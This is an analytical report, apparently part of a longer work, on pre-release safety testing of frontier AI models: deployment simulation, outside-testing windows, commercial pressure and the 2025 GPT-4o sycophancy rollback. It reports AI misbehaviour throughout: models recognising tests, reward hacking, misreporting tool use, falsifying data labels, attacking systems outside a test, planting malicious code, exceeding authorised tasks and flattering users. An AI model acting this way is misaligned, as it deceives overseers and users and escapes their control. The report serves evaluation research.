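Developers can also build tests out of real work. In a method called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then count how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour, and OpenAI uses these rates to predict how often each kind will occur after release. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on real conversations to check how accurate the predictions were.

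Simulating deployment comes close to the hidden tests in Chen and colleagues' model, because the AI starts each reply from a fixed conversation and remembers no other run. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs to check whether the tests were recognisable. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. It therefore mistook at most about one conventional test in a hundred for real work, much as in the earlier example where screening took a year.

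GPT-5.2 also did far more "metagaming" in conventional tests. OpenAI uses this term for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task itself. Williams and colleagues found it in 62% of runs on tests for scheming and 76% of runs on tests for reward hacking, where a model seeks a high score without doing the intended work. The rate was only 0.12% in real conversations and 0.08% in simulated ones. The similarity of these last two rates shows that the simulations lacked the most obvious clues, but it doesn't prove that the model could never tell them from real conversations.

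OpenAI tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, tracking 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

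Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods gave a prediction in 13 cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the existing test in seven.

The simulation had less of an advantage over a simpler method, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the two methods worked about equally well on average. The simulation came closer to the true rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including eight of the 11 whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but only three of the nine steadier kinds. A company deciding how far to trust a new version can thus use the old record as a fair guide to many common faults. The record fails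 for faults that have become more or less common in the new version, which are the ones the company most needs to be warned about.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, and they found after its release that the method would have revealed the behavior beforehand.

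The method's main weakness is that it can miss rare failures. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The simulation also covers a single reply at a time, so it may miss problems that develop as a user and a model respond to each other. Old conversations can't show what people will ask of a more capable model. The graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, which will stop working if future models hide their intentions or leave out important steps.

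Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files, websites and other programs. Running an unreleased agent on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to imitate those systems' responses, and replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A model was then given a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one. It initially chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model more information, such as the code as it stood at the time, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

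Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

In Chen and colleagues' model, every test seems to offer a misaligned AI the full gain R. Most conversations with a chatbot offer it little or nothing, so a misaligned AI could answer a million of them well without giving up much. Even a perfect simulation of ordinary use therefore gives good evidence about everyday faults, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do with a rare and valuable opportunity.

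### Limiting what an untested system can influence

A company may have to start using an AI system before it can find out whether the system is aligned. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how to limit the damage in that case. In its main example, an AI advises a hospital on which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 if not, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital knows from its records what share of patients need treatment, and it chooses which further facts about them to show the AI. The AI then reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. A misaligned AI can lie, but its report has to agree with the hospital's records.

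Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the hospital shows the AI a fact that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, and an honest AI says so. The hospital then gains 0.4 per patient. But a misaligned AI could claim that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the claim fits the records. The hospital would then treat the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and lose 0.6 per patient.

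The hospital can reduce this risk by letting the AI single out only a small group. Suppose 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only a fact that separates 1% of all patients from the rest. Even if everyone who needs treatment is among the other 99%, they make up only about a quarter of that group, so the AI can't persuade the hospital to treat the group with any report that fits the records. A misaligned AI can cause wrong treatment for at most 1% of patients, but an honest one can't help more than 1% either. Letting the AI influence the treatment of more patients increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm.

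Fudenberg and Liang describe their approach as complementary to Chen and colleagues' tests. Their approach works from the first day, even if the system is deployed only briefly or can recognise tests. The company could apply the same idea by letting a new agent decide only a small share of cases, provided the company's own records are good enough to rule out bad advice about the rest. The protection is weaker when the records leave the right decision in doubt. For example, if half of all patients need treatment, a misaligned AI that sees the same fact about 1% of patients can persuade the hospital to treat either that 1% or the other 99%.

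## Time allowed for outside testing before frontier model releases, 2023 to 2026

A company that buys an AI agent usually can't test the underlying model before its release. It relies on the developer's own tests and on a few outside evaluators who get pre-deployment access from the developer. These evaluators can look for rare dangers and hidden motives that few customers would think to check for. But tests that a model can't distinguish from real work take time to build, and many evaluators have had about a week or less.

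### Documented testing times

Developers usually describe outside testing in a system card, the safety report they publish with a new model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* (miclchen) collects what these cards and the evaluators' own reports disclose about testing time. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the list and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, but most entries include the source's original wording. The table adds later figures for GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, and for Claude Mythos 5.1, from *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

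The outside testers include UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute; Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage; and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. Red-teamers are people who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model.

| Release | Outside tester | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About 50 experts | About 7 months | Start of recruitment to launch |
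| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months | Start of testing to launch, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | First access to end of testing |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About 1 week | Most of the work |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | The work, by OpenAI's and METR's accounts |
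| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | First access to launch (the work took 3 weeks) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | First access to launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | The work |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Access |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Testing |
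| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | Testing |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AISI | None | No access before release |

Outside testing of GPT-4 took less than the full seven months, because that period starts when OpenAI began looking for experts. In *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of these experts for the Financial Times. They had about six months to test the model, but each spent only 10 to 40 hours on it. For 50 people, that makes 500 to 2,000 hours in total, which ten people working eight hours a day could do in 6 to 25 working days.

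The long window also let the experts see how the model changed in response to their findings. OpenAI retrained it during the testing, and those who tested its security noticed that its answers became considerably safer. An evaluator who has only a week can report a fault but can seldom test the correction.

Testers also do less work in a short window than its length suggests. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, had a week with Claude Opus 4.5, including "at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, which Anthropic called "fairly short notice".

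Deeper access to a model can partly make up for a short testing period because evaluators can learn more in a day. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access, where evaluators see only what the model writes, from deeper access that exposes its internal workings. An evaluator who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word can estimate how often it would give a certain answer without sampling the model many times.

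### Whether the windows have shrunk

The early rows of the table cover large groups of part-time experts, while the later ones mostly cover small specialist organisations running prepared tests, so the apparent fall from months to days may partly reflect this difference. It is safer to compare the same evaluator's experience with the same developer over time.

METR had six days with o1-preview, seven with GPT-4.5, and between 15 days and three weeks with o3. It then worked on GPT-5 for three weeks and on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two. Its time with OpenAI's models grew for about a year and then fell somewhat. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models went from seven days to eight, then to three working days and, for Mythos 5.1, to none. The documented times from 2026 are all eight days or less, but none of them are for METR, which had the longest windows in 2025. The figures support the claim that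 outside testers now often get only days, but they don't show a steady decline since 2024.

Undisclosed testing periods could change these findings. miclchen lists only models with a published duration and warns that many others had outside testing of unknown length. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google reported only that testers had access for "a number of weeks". Developers may be more willing to publish long testing periods than short ones, but evaluators may insist on mentioning short ones to explain the limits of their results. Which effect is larger is hard to know.

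A model may also miss outside testing before release for reasons other than haste. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time UK AISI had no part in pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. It had tested GPT-6 Astra a week earlier. Ticong notes that some weeks before Mythos 5.1 came out, UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its containment. Security concerns might therefore explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but Ticong points out that UK AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even though that model was also restricted to selected American organisations.

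### Evidence of commercial pressure

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models, and that the testing had become less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a person involved in testing o3 shortly before its release. This person said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less, and was now hurrying because demand had grown. Another source recalled that GPT-4's testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing.

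That last detail is the most direct evidence that a short window can miss something, but two months could mean very different amounts of testing. If the experts in Murgia's article spread their hours evenly over six months, each had done between 3 and 13 hours of testing after two months, which a full-time evaluator could do in two days. If OpenAI's own staff made the discovery, each may have spent hundreds of hours testing by then.

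According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had committed to testing whether a model could be misused, for example to make biological weapons, after further training on specialised data. Such tests need custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older and weaker models. Readers can check this against OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini, which gives a result of this kind for GPT-4o but none for the newer models.

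OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no agreed standard required the specialised training, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods.

The accounts of eight people with inside knowledge are good evidence that some testers had only days and that several of them thought this dangerous. The accounts are weaker evidence of what was typical, because satisfied employees have little reason to speak to a newspaper. METR worked on o3 for at least 15 days, so not every tester had less than a week. The sources attributed the hurry to competition with companies such as Google and Meta. That is plausible, but people who run tests may not know all the reasons for a launch date. The sources' accounts also do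 not show that the shorter tests missed anything dangerous.

The evidence about GPT-4o is firmer, because a member of the OpenAI team that tested it for catastrophic risks confirmed that the tests took a single week. In a Washington Post story of July 2024, carried by the Sun Journal, three anonymous sources said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush these new tests to meet a May launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. The team member, who also spoke anonymously, said a week was enough to complete them, but that the schedule had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

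Former employees also criticised OpenAI under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a former research engineer, described a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. Neither was describing the GPT-4o tests in particular.

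The single week is compatible with the 2.5 months in the table. Outside red-teamers had worked with unfinished versions since March, while the team testing for catastrophic risks spent weeks rehearsing so that it could start as soon as it received the model. That team had also agreed with the company's leaders that if a test turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Under this plan, a bad result would have meant launching a somewhat weaker model without delaying the launch, which would have made the result easier to act on.

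Red-teaming of GPT-4o continued until late June, more than a month after launch. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, so customers used the model for almost three months before they could read a full account of its testing.

Even a patient developer has reason to keep testing short if its models are short-lived. Suppose a successor will replace a model in six months, regardless of when the model is released. Delaying release by four weeks for testing then shortens the time the developer can sell the model by about 15%. If the successor were a year away, the same delay would shorten it by about 8%.

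Developers can avoid much of this delay by giving evaluators a checkpoint while they finish the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes early checkpoints as a regular part of its work with outside evaluators. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 testing an early checkpoint, and its report (copied on the Longterm Wiki) dates the access to a week before release. A former OpenAI technical employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints was bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Evaluators could check this for the behaviour they tested by repeating a sample of the tests on the released version, though a small sample could not rule out a change in rare failures.

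### What evaluators leave undone

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, before the model's launch on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than these dates suggest. It declined to give a formal assessment because it concluded that a proper one would need further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. This left customers without a result, but it also avoided giving them a few days of good behaviour as evidence of good intentions.

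Apollo did publish results for GPT-6 Astra, which it had three days to test, with access to the model's reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt included an explanation of the harm false labels would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its rate under such prompts is below 0.015%.

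Apollo nonetheless said that these low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because its testing time was limited and the model often said it was being tested. Apollo needed better tests rather than more trials, and people have to design those tests, build them and find their flaws.

UK AISI also ran out of time to finish testing Astra. It gave the model hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. The attacks would be much less worrying if Astra made them only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real. UK AISI was still running experiments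 to find out whether this was the case when OpenAI published the system card. UK AISI also couldn't finish testing how easily people could monitor Astra when it works as an agent.

These cases fit the general description by Charnock and colleagues, who argue that in one to three weeks evaluators can run public benchmarks and existing tests, try basic attacks and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. With more time, they can do all of this and run each test often enough for reliable statistics. The extra time reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers, since a rushed evaluator may report a capability that further testing would not confirm.

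Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of evaluators stays the same, so a longer window means more hours of work. A larger team could do more in a week, but some kinds of testing take a certain amount of time regardless of team size. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser. Experts then found that this version lacked some standard protections, so they asked the model to attack the official release, which took another 12 hours. An evaluator with three days could run many such attempts in parallel, but would have time for only one sequence in which people study the first result and correct the test.

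### The norm of 20 business days

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most of the systemic risks and evaluation methods it covers. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluators, states that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" when the system is substantially new.

Neither document makes this a strict legal minimum. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act, while other developers must show compliance another way. The word "most" allows exceptions, and Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't explain what "appropriate" access means. AEF-1 has no legal force, though a developer and an evaluator could write its terms into a contract.

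None of the windows in the table that opened after the Code appeared is close to the norm of 20 business days, or four weeks. UK AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 were 15% of it. GPT-5 has the best claim to meet the norm. METR's access began on 10 July 2025, the day the Code came out, and there were 20 weekdays from then until the day before the launch on 7 August. But METR delivered its first results on 1 August, after 17 weekdays, and miclchen notes that public information doesn't show whether METR's access lasted until the launch.

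If one outside group had only a short time to test a model, that doesn't by itself show that the developer broke the Code, because the developer's own staff or another evaluator may have tested it for longer. But it matters to customers who did the longer testing, because the developer's staff know the model best but work for a company that earns money from the launch.

According to Charnock and colleagues, longer testing windows occupy employees who must supervise the evaluators, may delay the release, and give the developer more time to change the model, so the version tested may differ too much from the one released. They think a minor update may need only basic access and information, while a model with much greater capabilities justifies more of both. The same reasoning could apply to testing time, since requiring four weeks for every small update would tie up scarce evaluators on models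 that had hardly changed.

Twenty business days would also be too short to observe behaviour that appears only over months of use, however many copies of the model the evaluator runs. When a computer can mark the answers, automated runs can collect as many results in days as the company's agent would in eight months of ordinary work, but those results wouldn't show such behaviour.

### How much more testers can do in a day

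OpenAI's reply about automation is partly persuasive. The company estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for almost 23 years. That excludes the computing used by the models attacking Astra. Much of this testing was done with access to Astra's reasoning and the rules of its safeguards, which made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for an outsider. The testing revealed new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks on software, and OpenAI then took measures against them.

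Outside testers have also become faster. OpenAI says private red-teaming firms with experience of several launches know its policies and safeguards better and have refined their methods. Testers may therefore learn more in a week in 2026 than they did in a month in 2023, at least about kinds of attack they already understand.

Another way to save time is to have outsiders check the developer's work without repeating it. OpenAI trained versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as it could make them, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Few evaluators have the equipment to do this, so OpenAI gave outside assessors its methods and results over several weeks and changed the final procedure in response to their comments. This kind of review can find mistakes in a test that took the developer months. But it depends on the developer's reports being complete, and assessors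 are less likely to find a danger that nobody at the company thought of.

### Assessments between releases

Outside assessment can happen independently of a launch. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies rather than particular products, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

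This design removes the launch deadline, which is the main reason to hurry. It also covers models that a company uses internally, which can do harm before anyone outside has heard of them. Tests timed for a public release come too late to prevent that harm.

But the companies kept considerable control over the pilot. Any of them could withdraw without METR telling the public, and they could remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned these removals only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Unlike in some of METR's earlier work, however, the companies had no right to approve the report. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with them and that this affected some of its decisions.

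A periodic assessment also goes out of date when models change. If evaluators assessed a company every six months and it replaced its model every two, two out of three models would be released and replaced between assessments. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as management and safety culture in depth at regular intervals, carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. Auditors should list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding should lapse when one of them no longer holds.

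Under such a system, a new model would still need its own tests before release. But evaluators would already have their contracts, tools and knowledge of the company, so they could spend even a short window testing what was new in the model.

### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI paused work on its models several times for safety reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that it paused some training of its latest models after a group of its agents broke out of a test and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on 18 August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a further pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

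OpenAI also abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

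Anthropic similarly decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. It offered the model only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

These decisions cost the companies sales, so they count against the view that developers always put near-term returns first. The reputation models also predict such decisions from a developer with a lot to lose. After the attack on Hugging Face, another serious incident would have done OpenAI more damage than a delay of weeks. It is harder to predict whether OpenAI would make the same choice after a year without serious incidents, with a competitor about to launch.

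The decisions also don't show that outside testers had enough time. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its internal tests, and the pauses followed containment failures. GPT-6.1 Astra failed those tests because it misbehaved where OpenAI could see it. A model with the same faults might have gone on sale in October if it had recognised the tests and behaved well in them.

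## What users learn from short use: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and coding agents

After a developer releases a model, its customers keep testing it in their own work. Suppose a company is considering a new agent, and one month of use will show whether it is good or bad. A good agent is worth g a month to the company, starting immediately. A bad one costs the company l in the first month and is then dropped. If p is the chance that the agent is good and δ is the company's discount factor, the trial is worthwhile when p × g/(1 − δ) is at least (1 − p) × l, which means p must be at least l(1 − δ)/(g + l(1 − δ)).

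If g is 1 and l is 9, a company that cares only about the present month must be 90% sure that the agent is good before trying it. At a monthly δ of 0.9 it needs to be only 47% sure, and at 0.99 only 8%, because the gains from using one good agent for years outweigh the losses from many failed trials.

Even a patient customer has less reason to try a short-lived agent. At a δ of 0.992, the company needs only a 7% chance that the agent is good for a trial to be worthwhile. If there is also a 15% chance each month that the developer will replace the agent, the company needs a 59% chance, or somewhat less if it also learns something about the replacement from the trial.

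A learner can also stop too early. Michael Rothschild showed this in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), about a shop that doesn't know which of two prices is more profitable and can learn only from its sales. Even if the shop experiments optimally, it may settle permanently on the worse price, because after a run of bad luck with the better one, it expects to lose more in sales now by trying that price again than the information would be worth later. A more patient shop is less likely to make this mistake but can still make it.

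The company could make the same mistake with an agent. Suppose a good agent has a good week two times in three and a bad agent one time in three, and the company drops the agent as soon as bad weeks outnumber good ones. It will drop a bad agent after three weeks on average, but it will also eventually drop half of all good agents. If it waits until bad weeks outnumber good ones by three, it will drop only one good agent in eight but keep a bad one for nine weeks on average. An impatient company gives up sooner, and after dropping a good agent it sees no further results that could correct the mistake.

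### Losses that come later

Now suppose that a bad agent does its damage after the trial instead of during it. Any agent saves the company money from the first day, but a year later a bad one causes a loss of 9, perhaps because its code works but contains a security hole. A company that cares only about the present month will adopt the agent however likely it is to be bad. The last column of the table shows the most that a company would pay today for a check that finds the fault in time to fix it, assuming a 30% chance that the agent is bad.

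| Company's monthly δ | Chance of a good agent needed for a trial, if the loss comes at once | Most it would pay for a check, if the loss comes after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 47% | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 2.39 |

If the check costs 1, only the most patient of these companies will buy it. An impatient customer therefore tends to reject good systems when failures show immediately, and to adopt bad ones unchecked when failures take time to appear. A patient customer learns no more from a one-month trial about a loss that takes a year to show, but has a reason to look for the fault in some other way.

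### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users had liked in a short test, then withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

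OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals. The update combined changes meant to help the model use feedback, memory and recent information, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. GPT-4o therefore probably learned to flatter from its training, whereas the model in the Confidence Game bluffed because its prompt rewarded bluffing.

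Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran A/B tests in which a small number of users tried the new version, and their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

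The A/B tests were weak evidence because they relied partly on the same ratings that OpenAI had just used in training. A more helpful model and a more flattering one would both have scored well. Testing with ten times as many users would have made OpenAI surer that people liked the update, but would not have shown why they liked it.

The testers' unease was better evidence, because they were comparing the model with OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour. How much better depends on how often such testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI doesn't report. If this happens often, blocking every update that feels slightly off would also stop many good ones.

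The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Withdrawing a model this quickly reduces l, the loss from trying a bad system. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI could not take back advice that some of them had already followed.

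In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, published on 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, but that is hard to do with short-lived versions. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. If it had waited six months to learn whether users were still satisfied with a version, it would have replaced that version at least twice by then.

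OpenAI also changed its release rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes mostly improve what OpenAI measures and don't lengthen the testing period. That is probably the right emphasis for sycophancy, because a fault common enough for OpenAI to notice in a weekend should also show up in a short test designed to find it.

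### Whether users trust a flattering model more

Experiments suggest that the A/B result was not a fluke. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to treat some participants' behaviour as justified and the others' as unjustified. After eight rounds of conversation, participants with the approving version gave higher ratings than the other group for the quality of its answers (9%), their trust in its ability (8%) and integrity (9%), and their likelihood of using it again (13%).

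The approving version also led them to rate themselves 25% more in the right in the quarrel and made them 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people read replies to imagined conflicts, gave similar results. Participants couldn't easily tell they were being flattered. In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants described the approving and disapproving models as objective or fair about equally often.

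These figures compare praise with blame. Neither version was designed to judge the quarrel fairly, so the experiment doesn't show how users would rate flattery against balanced advice. The participants also used the model only once, and the experiment relied on their predictions of what they would do later.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a fairer comparison. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two told to flatter, either mildly or strongly. All four answered 53% to 54% of ordinary test questions correctly. But when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended up right 82% of the time, the default 60%, the mild flatterer 45% and the strong flatterer 9%.

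Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, participants' trust averaged 3.73 for the accurate version and 4.26 for the default. They also found the accurate version less satisfying and less respectful than any of the others. Ratings for the default and the two flattering versions didn't differ significantly, although the accuracy of these three under pressure ranged from 60% to 9%. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed small differences in ratings, but it gives no sign that users noticed the large differences in accuracy among these three.

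In a separate study of 198 people who wrote emails with the model's advice, the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions. The default model may already flatter users as much as they want, which would explain why extra flattery gained nothing. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether participants disliked that the accurate version disagreed with them or only how it disagreed. They also measured accuracy and trust on different tasks, so they did not show that people knowingly prefer a wrong answer.

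People may judge flattery differently when they can check the facts. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) reports an experiment in which 50 people worked on factual questions with ordinary ChatGPT and 50 with a version designed to flatter. Those with the flattering version reported less trust in it and were less likely to keep using it. Another 70 participants were excluded, some because the flattering version had given accurate answers against its instructions, so the remaining errors may have been unusually easy to notice. Still, the result fits the others in suggesting that short use can expose a fault users are able to see. In a quarrel or a policy debate, users can't look up the right answer to check what the AI tells them.

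### What experience does to supervision

Programmers can often see whether code works, so users of coding agents should learn more from experience. In a study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of sessions with fully automatic approval rises with experience, from about 20% among new users to over 40% by 750 sessions.

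Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. But people also interrupt for other reasons. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied corrections or missing technical information, while in 17% they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

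The rise in automatic approval does not necessarily mean that users learned to trust the agent. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some people may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. The most experienced users are also an unusual group. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

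Even if nobody changed their habits, the share of users who always approve automatically could rise from 20% among new users to 40% among those who reach 750 sessions. This would happen if the other new users never approved automatically and were less likely to keep using the agent, so that the first group was 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions. Bad experiences could have a similar effect, since people whose projects the agent damaged may have stopped using it and dropped out of the figures. To rule out these effects, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and compare those whose agents had failed with those whose agents had not.

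In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) made this kind of comparison with AI models instead of human users. In a survival game, a model could pay a coin to check a teammate's answer, and relying on a wrong answer could be fatal. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that remembered nothing from earlier games. With a teammate that was always right, four of the six models cut their checking by about 60% to 85%. After two failures in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate, but only 24% when the same two failures were far apart. Since only memory and the teammate's record changed, Chen could attribute the drop in checking to the record, which isn't possible with Anthropic's figures for human users.

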